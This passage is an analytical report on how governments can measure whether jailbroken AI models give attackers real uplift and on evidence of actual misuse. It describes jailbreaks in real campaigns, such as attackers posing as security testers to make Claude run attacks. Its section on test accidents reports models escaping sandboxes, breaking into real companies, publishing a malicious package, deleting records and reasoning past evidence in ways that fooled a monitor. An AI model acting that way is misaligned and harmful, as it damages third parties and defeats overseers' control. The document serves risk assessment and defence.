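The confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result. Testers calculate its margin by adding p(1 − p)/n for the two groups, where p is a group's success rate and n is its size, then taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96. For web search, the margin is about 13 points on either side of 30.

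The jailbreak is the same in both rows. An official who compared it only with web search would conclude that it was dangerous, while one who compared it with the rival model would conclude that the trial had not shown it to add anything.

The trial has not shown that the jailbreak adds nothing, either, because the true uplift over the rival could be as high as 19 points. An uplift that large would matter a great deal if the exercise resembled an attack on a hospital. Narrowing the margin of error to five points would take about 760 people in each group. When a developer reports "no significant uplift", it is therefore worth checking how large an uplift its trial could have missed.

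### Which baseline to use

The best baseline for deciding whether to restrict a model is whatever attackers would use if the restriction took effect. That usually includes rival AI models. If criminals already have a working jailbreak for one, testers should compare against the jailbroken version. Testers should leave out tools the attackers cannot get. For example, Mythos 5 would be a poor baseline for a criminal gang because Anthropic supplies it only to approved organisations.

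Comparing a jailbroken model with web search shows how much AI helps attackers in general. To isolate the effect of the jailbreak, testers can compare the jailbroken model with the same model when its safeguards are working. For Fable 5, this mostly means comparing the jailbroken model with Opus 4.8, which answers the cyber requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag.

Anthropic used different baselines in two disputes in June. When a researcher published a supposed jailbreak of Fable 5, the company replied that the model's genuine outputs contained only general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek. In the Amazon case, it compared Fable 5 with other AI models. The claim about public sources, if true, is stronger because attackers would not need AI.

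Developers have started to use rival models as baselines in biology too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the developer, Reflection, tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. The trial covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work. Because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, Reflection concluded only that neither model gave novices material uplift. Comparing two models cannot establish that on its own, since both might help a lot, so the conclusion has to rest on how well the plans met the trial's checklist of 14 elements that a workable protocol would need.

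### The comparison tests on Amazon's findings

Anthropic seems to have run the only public comparison tests on Amazon's jailbreak. It checked whether less capable models could also identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that many could, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

It also tested the one case in which Fable 5 had written code demonstrating an exploit. Every model it tried produced the same demonstration: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model, so its success suggests that the demonstration was easy. Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model, so an American export order against Anthropic does not stop a foreign attacker from using it.

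If these results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. The tests are easy to check because most of the models are public and the government has Amazon's report. But Anthropic had a strong interest in the outcome, and it left out several details that affect how much the tests prove.

Anthropic did not say whether it told the other models where to look, and it gave no success rates. One model might find a flaw on every attempt, while another finds it once in 50 attempts among dozens of false alarms. Both "could identify" the flaw, but the first is far more useful to an attacker. Anthropic's own severity scale accounts for this by lowering the score for capability gain when a high false-positive rate means an expert has to pick the good outputs from the bad.

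Anthropic also says that "many" models found the vulnerabilities but "every" model wrote the demonstration, so some of the smaller models may have missed the flaws and written the demonstration only after someone pointed one out.

Fortune (2026) reports that the exercise used known vulnerabilities. The models' training data may have included descriptions of them, which would make strong and weak models look alike and keep the exercise from showing which were more capable.

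Even if a jailbroken model does no better than its rivals on a few tested tasks, it might do better on others. Suppose testers had drawn 20 tasks at random from all those that Fable 5's safeguards should block, and the jailbroken model had outperformed its rivals on none of them. The testers could then be 95% confident that it would outperform its rivals on less than about 14% of all such tasks. Amazon's researchers did not draw their tasks at random, so nobody can calculate even that loose a limit from their results.

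### Trials with novices in biology

Besides comparing models directly, researchers can measure uplift with a randomised trial that gives a model to some people and not to others. This method comes closest to the definition of uplift because it measures what people achieve, not just what the model writes. Two studies of novices doing biology, both published in February 2026, show how much uplift depends on the task.

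*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience over eight weeks in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. These tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

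Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the trial provides little evidence on whether AI helps. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

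Among participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. The formula from the worked example gives an uplift of about 14 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to 29. Participants with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

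The participants used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers, so the trial gives a rough idea of what a novice could do after a successful jailbreak in mid-2025. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work that people can do at a computer. Their participants answered hard biology questions and wrote code for biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI multiplied their odds of answering correctly by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Participants with AI still got most answers wrong, but they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with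 expert scores.

This study was smaller and only partly randomised. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 people with technical training and programming experience mostly did one long task each. Some participants had experience of testing or prompting AI models, so they may have got more help from the models than a typical novice would.

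One of its exceptions was a long virology task, on which people with AI scored 0.534 and those without it scored 0.582, so there was no uplift. Both groups had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues think this removed the advantage, because much of AI's contribution would have been finding that paper. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less reliable, but it illustrates how a better baseline can eliminate uplift.

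The models often performed better alone than the novices using them did. The novices ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions. A trial with untrained users may therefore underestimate what a determined attacker could get from the same model after a few months of practice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both studies, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped participants grow cells, but nearly all their participants had very little experience.

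### Expert-level answers without uplift

In July 2026, a month after the order against Fable 5, researchers mostly from Amazon published a method for deciding when uplift is large enough to matter. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue that to show uplift, testers have to specify who the attackers are, what other tools they have, and what size of improvement counts, as well as showing that the model can produce harmful outputs.

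The researchers applied this method to an unnamed, unreleased model. They had 527 people with limited scientific training write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some used the model, and some wrote a plan with a search engine and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale's range. It also had to appear both when people wrote new plans with the model and when they used it to revise old ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and reports that the updated model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

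The chemical results are the most relevant to jailbreaks. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 69% of the sampled cases, yet the model gave no material uplift over a search engine. A government that saw only a transcript of those instructions would probably have been alarmed. But the experts judged plans that nobody carried out, so the trial cannot show whether a small improvement in a written plan would have made a difference in practice.

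### The cyber trial that aged within months

The largest recent trial of cyber uplift reached a reassuring conclusion, but it was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. UK AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to test whether AI helped less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers divided 157 people about equally between groups with and without AI, and set them three hacking exercises, each requiring a chain of steps. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

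In general, AI did not significantly increase the number of people who completed a full attack. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised completion by 18 points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Novices' gains were largest on the first few questions, which suggests that AI mainly helped them get started. Half of the people with AI met refusals, so at least some of the models' safeguards were working, and jailbroken versions might have helped more.

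RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reported giving the same exercises to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run programs and act on a computer. Using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person supervising it needed no real knowledge of hacking.

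The second test shows that an official who cited the May trial in June as proof that AI gives novices little help would have been badly wrong. It also raised the baseline for Fable 5, because by the time Anthropic released that model, anyone could already buy an agent that completed exercises that people with chatbots had failed. The test had no human control group, and its targets did not defend themselves, so it does not show that novices could break into a well-run bank.

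UK AISI's estimates help explain why the results of RAND's trial became outdated so quickly. The institute measures the length of the cyber tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the institute's projections. Even at the February rate, the length would have more than tripled between the trial's start and its publication.

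A later experiment suggests that people still add to what AI can do alone. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, matched 40 participants in pairs by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. One member of each pair could use Claude Code with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Over eight hours, those with AI found more genuine weaknesses and reached more of the network, although the best individual score came from someone without it. The same model working alone did not get into any internal machines.

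Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite in biology, where models often did better without their users. Testers therefore cannot assume that either a model alone or a model with a novice is the worst case. They need to test both, and preferably a model with a skilled user as well.

### Benchmarks and expert judgement

Trials take months, which is too long for officials deciding how to respond to a new jailbreak. With benchmarks, a tester can run the jailbroken model and several rivals on the same tasks in a few days, and repeat the test whenever a new model appears. The rivals can then easily serve as the baseline.

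UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two such tests, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Letting a model process 100 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 10 million improved its performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no special skill. A tester who lets the suspect model process many more tokens than its rivals could therefore find an apparent uplift that comes only from the extra tokens.

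Fable 5 was particularly hard for outsiders to benchmark. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate it because some prompts were refused or went to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep a copy for 30 days. Without special access, outsiders could measure the public product but not the abilities a jailbreak might expose.

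Benchmarks also don't directly measure how AI changes actual attacks, but expert judgement can help to estimate this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) breaks nine kinds of cyberattack into steps. Experts use benchmark scores to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. The project used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. It also used AI models to simulate experts.

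This makes the assumptions explicit, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes. But the estimates may be far off. Before Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the main tasks. The trial found no uplift, as 6.6% of people without AI and 5.2% of people with it completed them.

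When a decision is urgent, officials will probably have to rely on a benchmark comparison first and ask experts what the difference in scores means. They should treat a human trial as a check on that judgement, and note which models the participants used before giving the trial much weight.

### Measuring ability after the bypass

A model may be less capable once someone has jailbroken it, so a test with the safeguards turned off can overstate what an attacker gets. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss. The quality of weapon instructions is hard to judge objectively, so they used questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics or multiple-choice biology questions, applied eight existing jailbreaks, and checked whether the answers were right.

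They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy before

The highest jailbreak tax, meaning the share of a model's normal accuracy lost when it is jailbroken, was 92%. On one set of school mathematics problems, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 normally got about 94% right. A jailbreak with a tax of 91% would reduce that to about 8%, even though the model no longer refused. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. How often a jailbreak got past the refusals did not predict how good the answers were, so a test report that gives only the bypass rate is incomplete.

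In the worked example, the model would succeed 60% of the time with its safeguards off, and the rival 45%. A jailbreak with a tax of 40% would cut the model's success rate to 36%, so attackers would do better to use the rival. In general, the jailbroken model is better only if the tax is below 1 − R/B, where R is the rival's success rate and B is the model's success rate with safeguards off, which gives a limit of 25% in this example.

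For the most dangerous tasks, the jailbreak tax can be much higher before the model's advantage disappears. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Firefox test, so a jailbreak would need a tax of about 90% to cancel that advantage. Even a jailbreak that badly degraded the model's performance could therefore give attackers substantial uplift, if it worked on this kind of task at all. Cunningham's team found losses equivalent to taxes of 56% and 34% on hard science questions, both well below 90%.

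This calculation assumes that a tax measured on short questions also applies to exploits. That may be wrong, because an exploit takes many steps and one mistake can ruin it. Nikolić and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now very old, so their numbers should not go into a finding about a current model. A tester could still use their method, running the same tasks with safeguards off, with the jailbreak, and on the best available rival model.

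If one jailbreak ruins the model's answers, attackers may look for another that doesn't. A large drop in answer quality is therefore a good reason to rate that jailbreak as less serious, but only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### The 2024 report on open-weight models

The Commerce Department had already considered how to judge what a model adds. In July 2024, its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had requested in Executive Order 14110.

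NTIA analysed the marginal risks and benefits of open weights, meaning what they add to the risks and benefits that exist without them. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, according to Public Knowledge, an advocacy group. It advised the government to monitor the risks and build the expertise to judge them, and it left open the possibility of restrictions later. According to the Benton Institute's summary, NTIA wanted officials to track how long open models take to gain the abilities of the leading closed ones.

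That time lag also helps in deciding whether to restrict a closed model like Fable 5, because it indicates how long a restriction could keep an ability away from attackers. If open models will catch up in six months, the restriction gives defenders at most about six months to repair their systems. It gives them no extra time if an unrestricted foreign model already has the same ability, and Anthropic says Kimi K2.7 can do what Amazon demonstrated.

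There is more evidence now than there was in 2024. Researchers have since run trials with hundreds of people, and agents can now carry out attacks that earlier chatbots could only discuss. NTIA's conclusion that the evidence did not support restrictions is therefore a poor guide for officials now. NTIA's question is still the right one, but the government has not answered it in its published statements about Fable 5.

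### If every model is only slightly better than the last

If a government judges each model only against its rivals, it can miss a large increase in risk that builds up in small steps. Suppose it restricts a model only if the model raises a novice's chance of carrying out an attack by at least 10 points over the best existing model. If ten models come out one after another and each adds 4 points, the novice's chance rises from 10% to 50%, but none of the models reaches the threshold.

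Measurement error makes this worse. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 9 points for the first step and 14 for the last, so testers might miss every individual step.

Progress in cyber capabilities does look somewhat like this. UK AISI found that each generation of models outperformed the one before, and estimated that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if seven models had come out at even intervals over 18 months, each would have handled tasks about 1.6 times as long as the one before, and the seventh would have handled tasks 14 times as long as the first.

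If two competing companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to what attackers can get from the other. Restricting only one model would achieve little, but restricting both might prevent a great deal of harm.

Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 have the same weakness. The company aims to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. As those models improve, Fable 5 may find increasingly serious flaws without breaking the rule. Anthropic argues that defenders benefit from finding flaws that attackers can already find. This is often true, but only if defenders fix the flaws in time.

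An uplift score can fall while the risk rises. In the Log4Shell example, uplift fell to zero because scanners now detect the flaw, and the danger fell too because defenders can use those scanners. But uplift would also fall to zero if a rival released a model that could find secret flaws just as well, and attackers would then have two dangerous tools instead of one. Both changes count the same on the severity scale, although only the first makes people safer.

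Officials can still compare the model with its rivals to judge whether restricting it would take anything away from attackers, but they cannot use that comparison to judge whether the total risk has become too high.

Officials can test every new model against a fixed baseline, such as web search without AI or the public models of a particular date, and separately against its current rivals. If a model scores far above both, there is a case for restricting it. If it scores far above the fixed baseline but about the same as its rivals, officials should consider rules for every model at that level, or help for defenders, instead of singling out one company.

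A fixed baseline would need some updating, because old tests become too easy and attackers' targets change. It also cannot help with models outside a government's reach, and no one can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Officials would therefore have to act before the first dangerously capable open-weight model is released, because every later model would be measured against a baseline that includes it.

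## Looking for actual misuse

Benchmarks and trials estimate what attackers could do with a model. A government can also look for attackers who have already used it.

### What would count as demonstrated harm

To show that someone's misuse of a model caused harm, officials need evidence of four things:

1. An attack took place against an identified victim.
2. The attacker used this model.
3. The model made a difference, because without it the attack would have failed, taken longer or done less damage.
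4. The victim suffered a loss that investigators can measure, such as stolen records, money or days without service.

If the government is complaining about a jailbreak, it also needs evidence that the attacker used one. People can misuse a model without bypassing its safeguards. For example, a fraudster who asks it to write a polite email posing as a bank's help desk may never be refused.

The third item is usually the hardest, because nobody can rerun the attack without the model. Investigators can compare the attack with what the same people managed before, or estimate how long the work would have taken them by hand.

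| Source | What it can prove | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider logs | Which model the attacker used, what it did and what it refused | The provider sees only part of what happens on the victim's systems, and outsiders rarely see the logs |
| Files recovered from attackers | What tools they used, and sometimes their whole conversation with the model | Finding them takes luck, and attackers may exaggerate their success |
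| Threat-intelligence reports | That the same attacker hit several victims, and by what methods | Outsiders often cannot check them, and many of the publishers sell security products |
| Victim reports | That a breach happened and what it cost | Victims may miss a breach or have reasons to deny it |
| Police and court records | Who did it, and a loss that the defence could dispute | They take months or years, and police may never find the attacker |
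| Classified intelligence | Who directed the attack and why | Neither the developer nor the public can test it |

Even good logs can point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes attackers who stole API keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to Claude. Their attacks then appear in the logs as the customer's activity. One political hacker used stolen keys for a month.

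The strongest cases combine the provider's evidence of what its model did with the victim's evidence of what it lost. None of the cases below seems to have led to a public court finding or an official estimate of the loss.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best-known report of AI-assisted hacking. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group convinced Claude that it was working for a security company on defensive tests. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself.

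Security experts quickly criticised the evidence. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", and another expert, Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. These indicators are traces such as the attacker's tools or the addresses of the computers used. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use them to work out whether the same campaign hit them. Anthropic told CyberScoop that it had more evidence of Chinese involvement than it could disclose.

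The missing indicators do little to weaken Anthropic's claim that the attackers used Claude, since the company could read its own logs. Their absence matters more for the rest of the account, because without them nobody else could confirm the break-ins or look for further victims. Anthropic also had mixed incentives, since the report advertised how capable its model was but also revealed that spies had fooled the model.

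The 80% to 90% figure describes how the attackers divided the work between themselves and the model. It doesn't measure uplift, because they might have been able to carry out the attack without the model.

### The Mexican government breaches

A campaign against Mexican public bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 is better documented, because the Israeli start-up Gambit Security found the attacker's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible material while looking for signs of recent attacks. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2026), the attacker claimed to be doing authorised security research. Claude objected to some requests, including one to delete logs, but the attacker eventually got past its safeguards, and Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated, confirmed the jailbreak and banned the accounts.

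Gambit says the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including material relating to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the records presumably include companies, duplicates or people who have died. Live Science reports that the campaign hit nine government agencies. Gambit did not know what, if anything, the attacker had done with the data.

Some of the supposed victims deny that they were breached. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco said the attack affected only federal networks. SC Media reports that the federal tax authority also dismissed the claim. Public bodies have a reason to deny losing citizens' data, but Gambit had an interest too, since it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

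The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, classifies the case as harm that has occurred. The entry's explanation is AI-generated and relies on the reports that the Mexican bodies dispute, so the classification does not amount to official confirmation. An official who cited both Gambit and the OECD would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

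A second company, the industrial security specialist Dragos, did examine part of the evidence. Its report *AI in the Breach* covers the attack on the water utility serving Monterrey, using more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos found that the attacker had seriously compromised the utility's office network in January 2026. Claude then identified a server linked to the systems that control water and drainage, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in them. It consulted the server's manuals and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

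Dragos' analysis is also the best evidence on whether Claude made a difference. Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program with 49 modules and kept improving it during the break-in. The techniques were all publicly known, but Dragos thinks Claude reduced days or weeks of programming to hours. Without Claude, the attacker might still have succeeded more slowly or with another model. Gambit says the attacker also asked ChatGPT for help with tasks such as moving through networks, while OpenAI says its models refused.

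There is strong evidence that someone jailbroke Claude and used it in a real attack, and fairly good evidence that it saved the attacker time. The size of the loss is much less certain. Dragos worked from material that Gambit had recovered, so a detailed statement from the tax authority about its own systems would add more than another analysis of the same files.

### Cases from Anthropic's September report

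Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses some of the criticism of its earlier one by including indicators of compromise for several cases. The table gives Anthropic's account of four groups that used Claude.

| Attacker | What Claude did | What people did | Reported damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian-speaking spies | Ran much of the phishing, and rebuilt malware when security products detected it | Directed the break-ins and refined Claude's instructions | Over 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency, and emails from at least two drone-parts makers |
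| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Nearly all the work of one data theft affecting over 40 companies in about 34 hours | Set the goals and demanded ransoms | Over a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| A French-speaking political hacker | Helped write an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw | Chose European political targets and published personal data | Internal access to at least 14 organisations, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |
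| Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | Searched security products for flaws around the clock | Developed the system and stepped in during break-ins | Citizens' names and addresses from a Southeast Asian agency, and student data from a company |

Microsoft published its own report in July on the spies' method of attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi, which gives outside support to that case. Anthropic does not name most of the victims, so outsiders still cannot check most of the losses.

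Anthropic argues that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is its own judgement, but it is consistent with what Dragos found in Monterrey. Anthropic also says that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new kind of technique, and that people directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. An attack that runs mostly by itself is therefore not necessarily more harmful than one directed by people.

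The most important detail for a government considering Fable 5 is that the attackers used only models from Anthropic's older and weaker families, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and only one other case of misuse on them, which involved distillation. It says the newer models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. That may partly explain the finding, but Fable 5 was also available to the public for only about two of the nine months covered.

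These attacks show that attackers can do serious damage with models that the June order left on sale. They would not support a finding that Fable 5 had caused harm, and restricting Fable 5 would not have stopped them.

### Cases that investigators inferred from the code

Without logs or conversations, investigators have to guess from an attacker's files whether AI helped to write them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described an exploit that criminals planned to use widely against a popular administration tool. The exploit used a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, to get around the second step of a login, although the attacker still needed a valid password.

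Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used AI to find and exploit the flaw. The script had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These are good reasons to suspect AI, but they do not identify the model. Google said only that it did not believe the model was Gemini. Google may also have stopped the attack before it began. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the attack too. The case is important evidence of the potential for misuse, but nobody has shown that it caused any damage.

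Some inferences about AI use are weaker. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026 and linked it to the earlier government breaches. It thought the attackers' repeated corrections to their scripts were consistent with AI use, but people also fix scripts by trial and error. The attackers' server also had a chat program for AI models, which was better evidence but did not show which model had written which script.

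OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers often use several models along with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. One company's logs may therefore contain only a few harmless-looking steps of an attack. Investigators would need records from the other providers to reconstruct the rest.

### Accidents during testing

Between July and September 2026, AI developers disclosed several break-ins that no human attacker had directed. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of a test environment, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

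OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude was doing exercises in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In one exercise, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 then used that company's login details to enter more of its systems. In a third, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

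Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. UK AISI reported a separate case in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

In some ways these incidents are better proven than the criminal cases, because the developers have complete transcripts and know which model carried out each attack. But they are poor evidence about jailbreaks, since nobody bypassed any safeguards. Anthropic's models were running without the classifiers that protect the public versions, and Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it has analysed in depth. A government could reasonably use the incidents to demand safer testing, as the European Commission may do,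 but should not count them as misuse by customers.

They also show that a developer's first account can be wrong even when it has every transcript. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly operational failures and said Claude had believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers altered the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also reported in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the real company's records, which it had not mentioned in July.

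### What an absence of recorded harm proves

The two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins. If organisations can overlook an attack on their own systems, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody is misusing a model.

Suppose investigators check n user accounts at random and find no harmful use. If a share p of all accounts were harmful, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, which is roughly the highest rate that is still compatible with finding nothing:

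(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 accounts, the bound is 0.3%. This assumes that the investigators recognise every harmful account they check. If their monitoring catches only a share d of them, the bound rises to 3/(nd). With d = 0.3:

3 / (1,000 × 0.3) = 1%

After checking 1,000 accounts and finding no harmful ones, the investigators still could not rule out that one account in 100 was harmful. A service with a million accounts could therefore have 10,000 harmful ones, or none.

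A developer can estimate d by having testers imitate attackers and counting how many its monitors catch. Anthropic did something similar when it ran new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the transcripts of its test incidents. They caught all the main incidents except the one involving Mythos 5, where the model had argued that nothing was real and the monitor's assessment relied on that argument. Criminals who try to hide may be even harder to catch, so tests could overstate d for the attackers who matter most.

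Searches of old records also miss things. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs but overlooked a group of runs that also had internet access, including the one behind the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The first review had therefore missed one of the four incidents now known, even though Anthropic was searching its own tests for something specific.

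### Fable 5's first three days

Fable 5 had been public for just over three days when Anthropic switched it off. If a model has been available for t days with no recorded harmful event, and each event has probability d of being recorded, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful events is about 3/(td) a day. With t = 3 and d = 0.3, this is 3.3 a day, or about 1,200 a year, so three days without a recorded event would not rule out frequent misuse.

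Even that calculation is too generous, because it assumes that the attacks investigators catch come to light immediately. Anthropic describes criminals who went from first access to bulk theft in hours, but finding out about attacks takes much longer. The Mexican campaign began in December, but Gambit did not publish its findings until late February. The January incident with Opus 4.6 was in Anthropic's own records but did not come to light until August.

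On 12 June, the absence of known victims was therefore almost no evidence that Fable 5 was safe, and no evidence that it was dangerous.

Officials could have learned more by asking Anthropic to search its logs for anyone else using Amazon's technique. A search for a known technique should have a higher d than general monitoring, and it can cover every account instead of a sample. If Anthropic had found 50 other users applying the technique to real companies' software, the government's case would have been much stronger. Neither side seems to have published such a search. Anthropic reportedly keeps this traffic for only 30 days, so officials who wanted a search would have to ask early and have the logs preserved.

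Anthropic's finding of no malicious cyber activity on Fable through August is more informative, because the model was back on sale throughout July and August. If d were still 0.3, 62 days without a recorded case would put the upper limit on harmful events at about one every six days. But this result mostly concerns the repaired safeguards and provides little evidence about the version that Commerce restricted.

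### Why open-weight models leave no provider logs

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer never receives the prompts or answers, so it cannot search them, ban the user or tell the police. A cloud company that rents out the model may have records, but an attacker can avoid leaving them by running the model privately.

The security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025) that attackers would run their models locally within a year and that reports based on providers' logs would miss them. This has happened only in part, since many of the attackers caught in 2026 were still using Claude, though these are the attackers whom providers can see. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*, a summary of Google's research from November 2025, lists Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese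 open-weight model, among the models that malware was already using to write code during attacks.

For open-weight models, investigators depend on what attackers leave behind, such as prompts inside malware, files on a seized computer or a server left unsecured. They will probably miss a larger share of cases than they do with hosted models, so d in the formula is lower. The value of n may be unknown because nobody can count the users.

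Comparing models by their number of recorded attacks is misleading. Claude may appear in more reports than an open-weight rival partly because Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes what it finds. A government that restricted the model with the most recorded attacks would penalise developers for monitoring and push attackers towards models that nobody monitors.

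## Weighing the risk and choosing the restriction

Officials deciding whether to restrict a model will seldom have proof that someone has used it to cause harm. They can still make a rough estimate of the harm to expect by multiplying four numbers:

expected harm = capable attackers × share who obtain the bypass × added chance of success × damage per attack

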